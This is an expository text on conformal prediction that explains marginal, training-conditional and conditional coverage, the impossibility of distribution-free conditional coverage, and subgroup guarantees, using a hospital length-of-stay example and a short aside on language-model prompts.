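# Marginal and conditional coverage guarantees in conformal prediction

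## Split conformal prediction and what its guarantee averages over

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. The set may be an interval of numbers or a short list of labels for an image. The method works with any model and is distribution-free, meaning its guarantee holds for every data distribution and with a finite number of examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to papers that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators published in 1998 and 1999. Split conformal prediction, the version most practitioners now use, followed in 2002.

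The chosen probability is an average over both the examples used to set up the method and the inputs that might arrive later. The prediction sets can therefore contain the true answer 90% of the time overall while missing it much more often on some inputs than on others.

### From a model to a prediction set

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long each new patient will stay. The input X consists of the age, diagnosis and test results that staff record at admission, and the answer Y is the length of the stay in days. A model f, fitted to past patients, maps each input to a single number, say 5 days. The hospital would rather have a range, which conformal prediction provides as a prediction set C(X). The set covers Y if it contains Y, and misses otherwise. The miscoverage level α is the highest probability of a miss that the hospital will tolerate, and 1 − α is the target coverage.

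Split conformal prediction uses a score s(x, y) to turn the model's predictions into prediction sets. The score measures how badly the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x, so a larger score means a worse fit. For numerical answers, a common choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|. If the model predicts that a patient will stay 5 days and the patient stays 7.5, the score is 2.5. For a classifier that gives each possible label a probability, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability of the label y.

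Split conformal prediction then takes four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data, the training set, and fix the score function.
2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the n examples in the other part, the calibration set, each with its true answer.
3. Sort these scores and let the threshold q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer that scores no higher than the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

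With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration patients, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 900.9, so q is the 901st smallest error. If that error is 2 days, every new patient gets the interval f(x) ± 2 days. For a classifier with the same α and 500 calibration images, q is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. When the calibration set is very small, k can exceed n, and the convention is then to set q to infinity and return all possible answers. A 90% target therefore needs at least nine calibration examples before the sets can exclude anything.

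The calibration examples must not be used to fit the model. A model usually fits its own training data better than new cases, so a threshold computed from training errors would tend to be too low. The guarantee also no longer applies if the hospital picks whichever of two fitted models has the smaller error on the calibration set. Explaining why is an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses the trade-off between a larger training set, which makes the model more accurate, and a larger calibration set, which makes the coverage more accurate.

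### Why the average coverage is at least 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list, even though they are not independent. In the hospital example, the assumption is reasonable if the new patient comes from the same stream of admissions as the calibration patients, but it fails if the hospital has since changed its discharge policy.

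Write S for the score of the new patient's true answer, s(X, Y). By step 4, the prediction set covers exactly when S ≤ q. The model is already fixed, so all n + 1 scores come from applying one function to exchangeable examples, and the scores are therefore exchangeable as well. Suppose for the moment that no two of them are equal. Then S is as likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores as the second smallest, or the largest: its rank is uniform on 1, 2, …, n + 1. And S ≤ q happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below S, which is to say when the rank of S is at most k. Hence

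P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1).

Rounding up adds something between 0 and 1 to the numerator, so

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 1,000 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the probability is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The lower bound holds even when scores tie. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the upper bound to *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). It holds as written when the scores have a continuous joint distribution. Otherwise, it grows by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

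The n + 1 in step 3 matters when there are few calibration examples. It counts the new example's score in the ranking, and leaving it out sets the threshold too low. With ten calibration examples, the plain 90th percentile is the ninth smallest score, which gives a coverage probability of 9/11, about 82%. The correct rule uses the tenth smallest score, which gives 10/11, about 91%.

This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate, so a bad model keeps its coverage but produces larger prediction sets. In the extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, where the scores are random noise, the prediction set is a random sample of the possible labels, just large enough to contain the right one as often as the user asked. The upper bound ensures that the sets do not cover much more often than that, so a wide interval reflects large errors in the model rather than overly cautious calibration.

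Full conformal prediction, the older version, does not split the data. For each candidate answer y, it adds the pair (x, y) to the labelled examples, refits the model on all n + 1 of them, and keeps y if its score does not rank too high among all the scores. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) describe this as a permutation test, repeated for every y, of whether the enlarged data set still looks exchangeable. The same ranking argument gives the same average coverage if the fitting ignores the order of the examples. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both fitting and calibration, so its intervals are generally narrower, but in principle it has to refit the model for every candidate answer.

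### Three probabilities that share a number

"The set contains the true answer with probability 90%" can mean at least three things, depending on which quantities one treats as random. D denotes the training and calibration data together.

| Kind of coverage | Statement | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | the data D, the test input X, its answer Y | nothing |
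| Training-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given D) ≥ 1 − α | the test input X, its answer Y | the data D |
| Conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x | the data D, the answer Y | the test input x |

The ranking argument proves the first line, which can be pictured as a long series of repetitions. In each, the hospital collects a fresh calibration set, computes a threshold from it, admits one new patient and checks whether the interval contained the length of that patient's stay. It does in about 90% of the repetitions.

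In practice, a hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every patient who arrives, so the rate it will experience is the second probability, coverage with D held fixed. That rate depends on which patients are in the calibration set. Its average over all possible calibration sets is at least 90%, but the rate for a particular set can be much lower. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case, in which a fraction 1 − α of data sets yield complete coverage, the remaining fraction α yield none, and the marginal guarantee still holds exactly.

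A patient would care most about the third probability, in which the input is fixed and only the answer and the data that set the threshold are random. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% marginal coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a 5% error rate that consists of 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

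Vovk calls the third kind object-conditional, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it test-conditional. Fixing the true label instead of the input gives label-conditional coverage. Vovk arranges the eight combinations of conditioning on the training data, object and label as the corners of a cube. The marginal guarantee, which conditions on none of them, is the weakest.

### How far one calibration set can stray

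Split conformal prediction escapes the worst case that Bian and Barber describe, as long as the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Vovk proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miscoverage on future inputs is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold whose coverage on future patients is at least 86.1%. With 10,000 calibration examples, the square root falls to 0.012.

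The formula follows from a counting argument. Let s be the score that a fresh example exceeds with probability E, where E is greater than α. The miscoverage rate can exceed E only if the threshold q falls below s. This requires at most αn of the n calibration scores to lie above s, although the expected number is En. Once the model is fixed, the calibration scores are independent, so the number above s behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability E. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of so few heads by exp(−2n(E − α)²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for E gives the formula.

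Vovk calls the inequality "simple but somewhat crude". If the scores have no ties, a sharper bound comes from the exact distribution of coverage across random calibration sets, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, this is Beta(901, 100), which has a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. Only one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below roughly 88.4%, compared with the inequality's bound of 86.1%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage at this size typically lies between 88% and 92%, and so suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes.

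A user who wants coverage of at least 90%, rather than 90% on average, can run the method at the stricter level α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.061 in the example. Coverage on future patients is then at least 90% with 95% confidence. α′ must be positive, which requires about 150 calibration examples for these values of α and δ.

Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee, but not for a guarantee about coverage given the calibration set. Suppose a fixed list of 1,001 patients is put in random order and the first 1,000 form the calibration set. The order is exchangeable, and the last patient's interval covers that patient's outcome with probability 90%. But knowing the first 1,000 patients also identifies the last, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1.

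Full conformal prediction has no counterpart to Vovk's bound, even for independent examples. Bian and Barber showed that whenever no single input has positive probability, one can construct a fitting algorithm for which coverage is at most 1/n² with probability at least α − 6√(log n/n). This limits what can be proved for all algorithms, but it is weak evidence about what happens in practice. At α = 0.1 the lower bound on that probability is positive only above about 38,000 examples, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the score in their version of the counterexample as "highly degenerate". Full conformal prediction may well avoid such low coverage with the scores that people actually use. For split conformal prediction, Vovk's bound limits the probability of low coverage whatever score is used.

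### Easy and hard inputs

With a large calibration set, the coverage for a particular D is therefore likely to be close to its average over D. That coverage is still an average over inputs, and a small calculation shows how much coverage can differ between inputs.

Suppose that 90% of the hospital's admissions are easy: routine cases in which the model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 day. The other 10% are hard, with complications that raise the standard deviation to 3 days. The score is the absolute error and α = 0.1. As the calibration set grows, the threshold q settles at the value for which

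0.9 × P(|Z| ≤ q) + 0.1 × P(|Z| ≤ q/3) = 0.9,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term counts the easy patients whose error is within q, the second the hard ones. The solution is q ≈ 1.93, so every patient receives the interval f(x) ± 1.93 days.

This interval covers about 95% of easy patients and about 48% of hard ones. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.48, or 90% to within rounding, as the theorem requires. Hard patients make up a tenth of admissions but account for just over half of all misses. To cover 90% of each group, the hospital would need a threshold of about 1.64 days for easy patients and 4.93 days for hard ones. The shared threshold is much closer to the first because nine in ten patients are easy.

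More calibration data would not fix the low coverage of hard cases. With 1,000 calibration patients, the threshold is usually between about 1.8 and 2.1 days, and coverage of the hard cases is between about 45% and 51%. With a million patients, that coverage would be 48% almost every time. Vovk's bound still holds, because coverage over all future admissions, easy and hard together, does approach 90%. A hospital that checked how often its intervals contained the actual length of stay would therefore miss the problem. It would find 90% and conclude, correctly, that it had implemented the method as intended.

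The imbalance arises because the absolute error measures all patients on one scale. An error of 2 days is unusual for an easy case and ordinary for a hard one, but both get the same score. If scores have a similar distribution in every group, a single threshold gives each group coverage close to the target. The marginal guarantee holds whether or not the distributions are similar, so users can't infer from it that each group's coverage is close to the target.

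The 48% is also an average. Some of the hard patients may have a rare condition for which the model's errors are even larger and coverage is lower. If the hospital can recognise hard cases at admission, it can compute a separate threshold for them. This corrects the imbalance between the two groups but not any imbalance within them. If the hospital kept dividing patients into smaller groups, it would run out of calibration examples long before it reached individual patients. When inputs almost never repeat, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without further assumptions, unless it returns sets too large to be useful.

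## Why no assumption-free method can guarantee coverage at every input

Conditional coverage is easy to achieve when the distribution is known. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, Lei and Wasserman (2012) give an example in which X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Since X carries no information about Y, the interval from −1.645 to 1.645 covers Y with probability 90% at every x. A method that aims only for marginal coverage and small sets can fall far short of conditional coverage. The smallest region of the plane that contains (X, Y) with probability 90% is a disc of radius 2.15. If the prediction sets are vertical slices of that disc, they cover Y about 97% of the time at x = 0, 56% of the time at x = 2, and never when |x| > 2.15.

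Conditional coverage becomes difficult to guarantee when the distribution is unknown. A method has distribution-free conditional coverage if, for every distribution P, its conditional coverage is at least 1 − α at almost every input x when the examples are drawn independently from P. "Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of inputs with probability zero.

### The theorem

An atom is a single input with positive probability. If a hospital records only a diagnosis code, every code in use is an atom, but if it records blood pressure to unlimited precision, there are no atoms.

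Vovk proved the following, building on a lemma of Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method has distribution-free conditional coverage at level 1 − α. Then for every distribution P, and for almost every input x that is not an atom of P:

- if the answers are real numbers, C(x) has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α;
- if the answers come from a finite list of labels, C(x) contains each label with probability at least 1 − α.

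Both probabilities are over the data D. A set that has infinite length with positive probability also has infinite expected length, and Barber and colleagues state the result in terms of expected length.

The theorem's conclusion holds for every distribution, including very simple ones, so a method with the guarantee cannot return narrow intervals when the data are well behaved and wide ones only when they are erratic. Even if every patient's stay were an exact linear function of their blood pressure, the method would return a set of infinite length for at least 90% of data sets. Split conformal prediction returns finite intervals once it has enough calibration data, so its conditional coverage must fall below 90% for some distributions, though not necessarily for the hospital's own.

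The theorem's bound of 1 − α cannot be raised. A method that ignores the data and tosses a biased coin, returning all possible answers with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, has coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input and for every distribution. By the theorem, no method with distribution-free conditional coverage can do better than this at inputs that are not atoms.

Lei and Wasserman's lemma gives a higher probability, 1, that the lengths grow without limit near every non-atom, but this is slightly too strong. Suppose α = 0.1 and the data set has at least ten examples. Consider a method that uses no randomness beyond the data and returns the empty set if the first answer is strictly larger than each of the next nine, and all real numbers otherwise. It returns the empty set with probability at most 1/10 under any distribution, so coverage is at least 90% at every input. Yet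 when answers are continuous, the method returns the empty set at every input for one data set in ten.

### A question with four options

Suppose a classifier answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and its inputs are vectors of real numbers that never repeat exactly. With α = 0.1, a method that guarantees conditional coverage must include each option with probability at least 0.9. The expected size of the prediction set is the sum of these probabilities, so the method returns at least 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options on average.

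This bound applies however easy the question is. If A is always correct at this input and the classifier gives it a probability of 99.9%, the set still contains B for at least 90% of data sets. A method can reach the minimum of 3.6 by returning all four options 90% of the time and none otherwise, or by dropping each option independently with probability 0.1, which leaves all four about 66% of the time. Neither set carries any information about the question. For comparison, if the classifier's top choice is right on 92% of questions, returning only that choice gives 92% marginal coverage with one option per question.

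The bound is proportional to the number of possible labels. It is 1.8 labels when there are two and 900 when there are 1,000. If answers can be text of any length, there are infinitely many possible answers, and the corresponding result of Tibshirani and colleagues shows that the expected number in the set is infinite.

### A proof that changes one input

Tibshirani and colleagues derive the result from a correspondence between prediction sets and hypothesis tests. Any method, conformal or not, defines a test that takes the data D, an input x and a candidate answer y, and rejects y when y is not in C(x). The set misses the true answer exactly when the test rejects it, so conditional coverage means that the test rejects a true answer with probability at most α, at every input and for every distribution. The set is larger when the test has less power, meaning a lower probability of rejecting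 a candidate that did not come from the true distribution.

Take a distribution P, an input x₀ that is not an atom, and K possible labels. The proof has four steps.

1. Draw the data D from P, and separately draw a label U at random, with each of the K labels equally likely. The chance that C(x₀) contains U is its expected size divided by K. So the expected size is K × P(U ∈ C(x₀)), or K times one minus the power of the test against random labels.
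2. Define a second distribution, P̃. It has the same inputs as P and the same answers everywhere except at x₀, where all K labels are equally likely.
3. If P̃ is the true distribution, U behaves exactly like a true answer at x₀. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including P̃, so C(x₀) must contain U with probability at least 1 − α when the data come from P̃.
4. Since x₀ is not an atom, the probability that any of the n examples in D has x₀ as its input is zero. Data from P and data from P̃ therefore have the same distribution. The set C(x₀) depends only on the data and x₀, so it must also contain U with probability at least 1 − α when the data come from P.

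Steps 1 and 4 give an expected size of at least K(1 − α), which is 3.6 for the four-option question. For the statement about each separate label y, if P̃ always gives y at x₀ instead of a random label, the same steps show that C(x₀) contains y with probability at least 1 − α.

Numerical answers need one more step, because no distribution is uniform over all real numbers. If the answers at x₀ are uniform between 0 and 100 days, then by the same argument C(x₀) includes at least 90 of those days on average. With a range of 1,000 days, it includes at least 900 on average. Because the range can be arbitrarily long, the expected length of C(x₀) is infinite.

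Changing the answers at x₀ does not affect marginal coverage, because marginal coverage is an average over inputs and a new patient has input x₀ with probability zero. A method can therefore fail completely at x₀ and still have 90% marginal coverage. Conditional coverage requires 90% coverage at x₀, as at every other input, although the data contain no examples of x₀.

Ruling out P̃ requires an assumption about how answers vary between inputs, and a distribution-free guarantee makes no such assumption. The assumption would be sensible, since it seems absurd for patients with a blood pressure of exactly 131.4072 to have stays unrelated to those of patients at 131.4071. But the hospital could not base it on its data alone, because P and P̃ generate the same data with the same probabilities.

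### The original argument

The short proof relies on a slightly stronger definition of conditional coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every input in the support of the distribution, the smallest closed set that has probability 1. Under the "almost every" definition, a method may fail at x₀ without breaking its guarantee, so changing the answers at that one input would not prove the result.

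Vovk, following Lei and Wasserman, changes the answers in a small region instead. If the theorem were false for numerical answers, there would be a region of non-atoms, with positive probability, in which the sets have length at most L with probability noticeably above α. Because the region contains no atoms, one can shrink it until a data set of n examples very rarely includes an input from it, while keeping its probability positive. Now replace the answers in the region with a uniform distribution over a range of length 1,000L. The data look almost the same, so the method still returns sets no longer than L with probability above α. Such a set covers at most a thousandth of the new range, so for a wide enough range the method misses more than a fraction α of the answers in the region, which contradicts the guarantee.

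This version takes more work because it requires a bound on how much the change in the region affects the distribution of the data, but it gives a stronger conclusion for numerical answers. The short proof shows that the expected length is infinite, which can happen even if infinite sets are rare or never occur, whereas Vovk's proof shows that the length itself is infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

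### Inputs that repeat

The theorem does not apply to atoms, and Vovk describes a method that works for them. To predict at an input x, the method computes the threshold using only the calibration examples whose input is x. These examples and the new one are exchangeable, so the ranking argument for marginal coverage gives coverage of at least 1 − α at that input.

Suppose a hospital uses only the diagnosis code as its input and has 10,000 calibration patients. A code that accounts for 1% of admissions appears about 100 times. With 100 patients who have that code and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest of their scores, and coverage for patients with that code is at least 90%. A code with fewer than nine calibration patients gets an infinite interval. Adding age, sex and twenty test results to the input would split each code into many rarer combinations, most of which would appear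 once or not at all in the calibration data.

### Rare prompts

Computers store every input with finite precision, so in practice no input is truly continuous. For example, a prompt to a language model is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, and every prompt that users might send can have positive probability. Each prompt is then an atom, and the theorem as stated does not apply to it. This makes little practical difference, because an atom helps only if it appears in the calibration data.

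The short proof extends to this case with one change. Let p be the probability of the prompt x₀. Data from P and P̃ now differ only if x₀ appears among the n examples, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Subtracting this from 1 − α gives a lower bound on how often the set contains any particular label:

P(y ∈ C(x₀)) ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ − α.

For the four-option question with α = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the bound gives these averages:

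| Probability of the prompt | Expected appearances in the data | Smallest possible average number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 3.60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 3.56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.07 |

The bound falls to zero when a prompt is expected to appear about 2.3 times, while the method that uses only exact matches needs at least nine actual appearances. A prompt with a probability of one in a million would appear nine times on average in a data set of about nine million examples.

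The bound also applies when the method uses a pretrained language model. The model is a fixed part of the method, and a distribution-free guarantee must hold even if what the model has learned about a prompt is wrong. The model can make the prediction sets small, but only calibration examples or an assumption can justify relying on it at a particular prompt.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, prove a general version for numerical answers. They call a distribution of inputs (ε, δ)-indiscrete if every set of inputs with probability at least δ contains a smaller set whose probability is positive but no more than ε. Their result applies to distributions that are (ε/n, δ)-indiscrete. For prompts, this means that those with a probability above ε/n together make up less than a fraction δ of all queries. A method with distribution-free conditional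 coverage must then return sets of infinite length with probability at least

1 − α − 2√ε

at all inputs except a set whose total probability is below δ.

With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a prompt counts as common if its probability is above one in 100,000. If common prompts make up less than 20% of queries, the method returns infinite sets at least 70% of the time for more than 80% of queries. The 2√ε term comes from a general inequality and is rather loose. In the four-option case, the direct calculation shows that each label is in the set at least 89% of the time for every prompt that is not common.

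The difficulty therefore depends on how the probability is spread over inputs, and the number of possible inputs can be a poor guide to that. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies confidence intervals for the average answer at each input. It measures the spread by an "effective support size", which is roughly the number of inputs needed to account for all but a small fraction of the probability. A form with ten yes-or-no questions, twenty age bands and fifty diagnoses allows about a million combinations. If a few hundred of these describe nearly all patients, the hospital can calibrate separately for most of the people it admits. Separate calibration is likewise possible for short questions that a chatbot receives many times in identical form, but not for long prompts that users write themselves.

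Duchi and colleagues also apply the idea to data from several sources, such as hospitals. A guarantee for each hospital, including one that contributed no data, again requires infinite intervals most of the time if individual hospitals have small probability relative to 1/m, where m is the number of hospitals in the data. For simplicity, they prove this for methods whose intervals have the same length for all patients within a hospital.

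### Assumptions that connect inputs

The proof depends on being free to change the answers at x₀ and leave all others alone. An assumption that connects the answers at different inputs removes this freedom. The classical example, which both Vovk and Tibshirani and colleagues mention, is the linear Gaussian model. It assumes that

Y = xᵀβ + noise,

where x is a vector of d numbers, β is a vector of unknown coefficients, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and the same unknown variance σ² at every input.

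Let β̂ be the least-squares estimate of β from n examples, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and let σ̂² be that minimum divided by n − d. Write 𝐗 for the matrix whose rows are the n inputs, and h(x) for xᵀ(𝐗ᵀ𝐗)⁻¹x, which grows as x moves away from the bulk of the data. The textbook prediction interval is

xᵀβ̂ ± t σ̂ √(1 + h(x)),

where t is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Student's t distribution with n − d degrees of freedom.

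The prediction error, Y − xᵀβ̂, is the sum of two independent parts: the noise in the new answer, with variance σ², and the error in the estimated mean, with variance σ²h(x). The sum is normal with variance σ²(1 + h(x)). Divided by σ̂√(1 + h(x)), it follows Student's t distribution whatever the values of β, σ and x. The interval therefore covers Y with probability exactly 1 − α at every input, including inputs that have never occurred. It is also finite, because the linear model uses examples at other inputs to estimate the mean at x₀. The altered distribution P̃ is not linear and Gaussian, so the interval need not cover answers drawn from it.

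For example, suppose a hospital predicts length of stay from age with a straight line fitted to 22 patients, whose ages have mean 50 and standard deviation 20. If σ̂ is 1 day and α = 0.1, the interval is ±1.76 days for a patient aged 50 and ±1.91 days for one aged 90. The second interval is wider because the line is estimated less precisely far from the average age. If the model is true, both intervals have 90% coverage, even if none of the 22 patients was 90 years old.

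If the model is false, the method loses both this guarantee and the marginal one. In the hospital example, 90% of admissions are easy and 10% are hard, with standard deviations of 1 day and 3 days. Suppose a linear model predicts the mean correctly for both groups, so that only the assumption of equal variance is wrong. With many patients, σ̂ approaches √(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9), or 1.34 days, and the interval approaches ±2.21 days around the prediction. It covers 97% of easy patients and 54% of hard ones. The overall rate here is 93%, but the method does not guarantee at least 90% when the errors are not normal.

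Other assumptions also connect inputs. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, methods can approach conditional coverage as the data grow. Bayesian prediction links inputs through a prior distribution. Without any such assumption, the remaining option is to require coverage over sets of inputs instead of single inputs, but guaranteeing coverage over every large set is almost as hard.

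## Why covering every large subgroup is almost as hard

A hospital might accept that its intervals fail for a few unusual patients, as long as they don't fail for a whole tenth of its admissions. Barber and colleagues turn this idea into a weaker version of conditional coverage. Choose a share δ between 0 and 1. For every distribution, and every set G of inputs with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ, the method must satisfy

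P(Y ∈ C(X), given X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, average coverage must be at least 95% within every group that makes up 10% or more of patients. A group can be any set of inputs, such as patients under 25 or a collection of patients with nothing in common. When δ = 1, the only group is the whole population, so the guarantee is marginal coverage. Requiring the guarantee for every positive δ gives conditional coverage.

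The subgroup guarantee also limits how many individual inputs can have low coverage. If 10% of patients had individual coverage below 95%, those patients would form a group that violates the guarantee. An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that guaranteeing 95% coverage for most individual patients is essentially equivalent to the subgroup guarantee, so it is not much easier to achieve.

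### A stricter marginal level is enough

Any method with marginal coverage of at least 1 − αδ satisfies the subgroup guarantee. This is Lemma 1 of Barber and colleagues, and the proof takes one line. The misses inside a group G are some of the misses overall, so if G has probability at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss and X ∈ G) = P(X ∈ G) × P(miss, given X ∈ G) ≥ δ × P(miss, given X ∈ G).

Dividing by δ shows that the method misses at most a fraction α of the answers in G. In effect, the hospital prepares for the worst case, in which every miss falls in the same tenth of its patients.

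For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the hospital needs marginal coverage of 99.5%. Suppose its model predicts the mean stay perfectly and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 day. The interval then widens by 43%, from ±1.96 days to ±2.81 days. It widens by more if large errors are more common. The table compares normal errors with errors that follow Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. The last column gives the number of calibration examples that split conformal prediction needs to return a finite interval.

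| Smallest group share δ | Marginal coverage needed | Half-width, normal errors | Half-width, heavy-tailed errors | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (marginal coverage) | 95% | 1.96 | 4.30 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.81 | 14.1 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 3.48 | 44.7 | 1,999 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 4.06 | 141 | 19,999 |

This looks crude because it widens every patient's interval, even in groups that may not need it. One would expect a better method to find the groups with low coverage and widen only their intervals.

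### No method does much better

Theorem 2 of Barber and colleagues rules this out. Let L(1 − β) be the smallest average length that prediction sets can have under a distribution P if they cover a fraction 1 − β of answers and their designer knows P. If a method satisfies the subgroup guarantee, then for every P whose inputs have no atoms, the average length of its sets is at least

inf over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

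At c = 1, the expression is L(1 − αδ), the shortest average length possible with the marginal coverage that Lemma 1 requires. Smaller values of c correspond to a randomised construction. Take a method with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, which by Lemma 1 covers at least 1 − cα of the answers in every large group. For each new input, keep its prediction set with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα) and otherwise return the empty set. Coverage in every large group is then at least

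(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × (1 − cα) = 1 − α.

At c = 0, this becomes the familiar coin toss between all possible answers and the empty set.

For both error distributions in the table, the minimum is at c = 1, so the half-widths listed there are lower bounds for every method. For normal errors with δ = 0.1, the best possible is ±2.81 days. The coin toss helps a little when α is larger. With normal errors, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the best value of c is about 0.62, which reduces the average half-width from 2.33 to 2.28 days. But about 9% of patients then get an empty set, so few hospitals would want to use the coin toss.

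The bound does not depend on the number of examples n, so a hospital with a million patients on record faces the same limit as one with a thousand. But unlike the theorem about single inputs, this one allows finite intervals. If the errors have thin tails and δ is not too small, a hospital might find the extra width acceptable.

### From groups of inputs to groups of outcomes

The proof shows that the subgroup guarantee implies something much stronger. Let B be any set of input–answer pairs with probability at least δ, such as all patients whose stay differs from the prediction by more than 1.64 days. These are about 10% of patients when the errors are normal. The method must cover at least 1 − α of the answers in B too, even though B consists of the patients whose stays were hardest to predict. The argument has four steps:

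1. Draw a very long list of M patients from P, together with their lengths of stay. Since the inputs have no atoms, no two patients on the list share an input.
2. Treat the list as a distribution P′, from which one draws patients at random with replacement. Under P′, each input has exactly one answer, so the listed patients in B are also a group defined by inputs alone. Call this group G.
3. One can weight the list so that G has the same probability under P′ as B has under P, which is at least δ. The guarantee holds for P′, so the method covers at least 1 − α of the answers in G.
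4. If M is much larger than n², a sample of n + 1 patients from the list almost never contains the same patient twice, and it then looks just like a sample from P. The method must therefore cover at least 1 − α of the answers in B when the data come from P.

With n = 1,000 and a list of a billion patients, the chance of a repeat is about 0.05%, and a long enough list makes it as small as we like.

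To see where the level 1 − αδ comes from, suppose that the method's prediction sets depend only on the input, as they nearly do when the calibration set is large. Let B be the set of pairs that the method misses. B must have probability below δ, because otherwise the method would have to cover most of the pairs in B. Now add covered pairs to B until its probability is exactly δ. The method can miss at most a fraction α of this larger set, which contains all of its misses, so it misses at most αδ of all pairs. The full proof needs c because it also handles prediction sets that vary with the data or with a coin toss.

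Someone who knew that the errors were normal could use the interval f(x) ± 1.96. It covers 95% of the answers in every group of patients, however small, but misses every answer more than 1.96 days from the prediction. When inputs never repeat, the data cannot rule out that the patients with those missed answers form a group that one could have recognised at admission. The subgroup guarantee must hold in that case too, so the method has to cover most of their answers.

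### Restricting the groups

Most of the groups in this argument are of no interest. A patient might want to know that the intervals are reliable for similar patients, but would probably not care whether they are reliable for people who have nothing in common except long stays. Barber and colleagues therefore fix a collection of groups in advance and require coverage only for groups in the collection that have probability at least δ. The collection might contain all age ranges, or all balls (sets of inputs within some distance of a central point).

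Whether this helps depends on how flexible the collection is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A collection *shatters* a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group in the collection contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the collection shatters.

Age ranges, for example, shatter the two ages 30 and 60, because a range can contain neither, only the first, only the second, or both. They cannot shatter three ages, because any range that contains the youngest and the oldest also contains the one in between. The VC dimension of age ranges is therefore 2. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1, and for the collection of all possible groups it is infinite.

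The VC dimension of a collection of sets is the largest m for which the collection shatters at least one set of m points. The lower bound below uses a stricter version, the almost-everywhere VC dimension, which requires the collection to shatter almost every set of m points. For balls in d dimensions, both equal d + 1.

### The largest threshold over all groups

Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to any such collection, as long as it includes the whole population. With n calibration examples, their method works as follows:

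1. Fit a model and compute the absolute error of each calibration example, as usual.
2. Keep every group that contains at least δn(1 − √(2 ln n/(δn))) calibration examples. This cutoff is a little below δn, so that the method rarely drops a group whose true probability is at least δ.
3. For each group that remains, compute a threshold from its own members. If it has N members, the threshold is their k-th smallest error, where k = ⌈(1 − α + 1/n)(N + 1)⌉.
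4. For a new input x, find all the remaining groups that contain x and use the largest of their thresholds.

With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the method keeps groups with at least 63 members. In a group of 100, it uses the 97th smallest error as the threshold, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction within the group would use the 96th.

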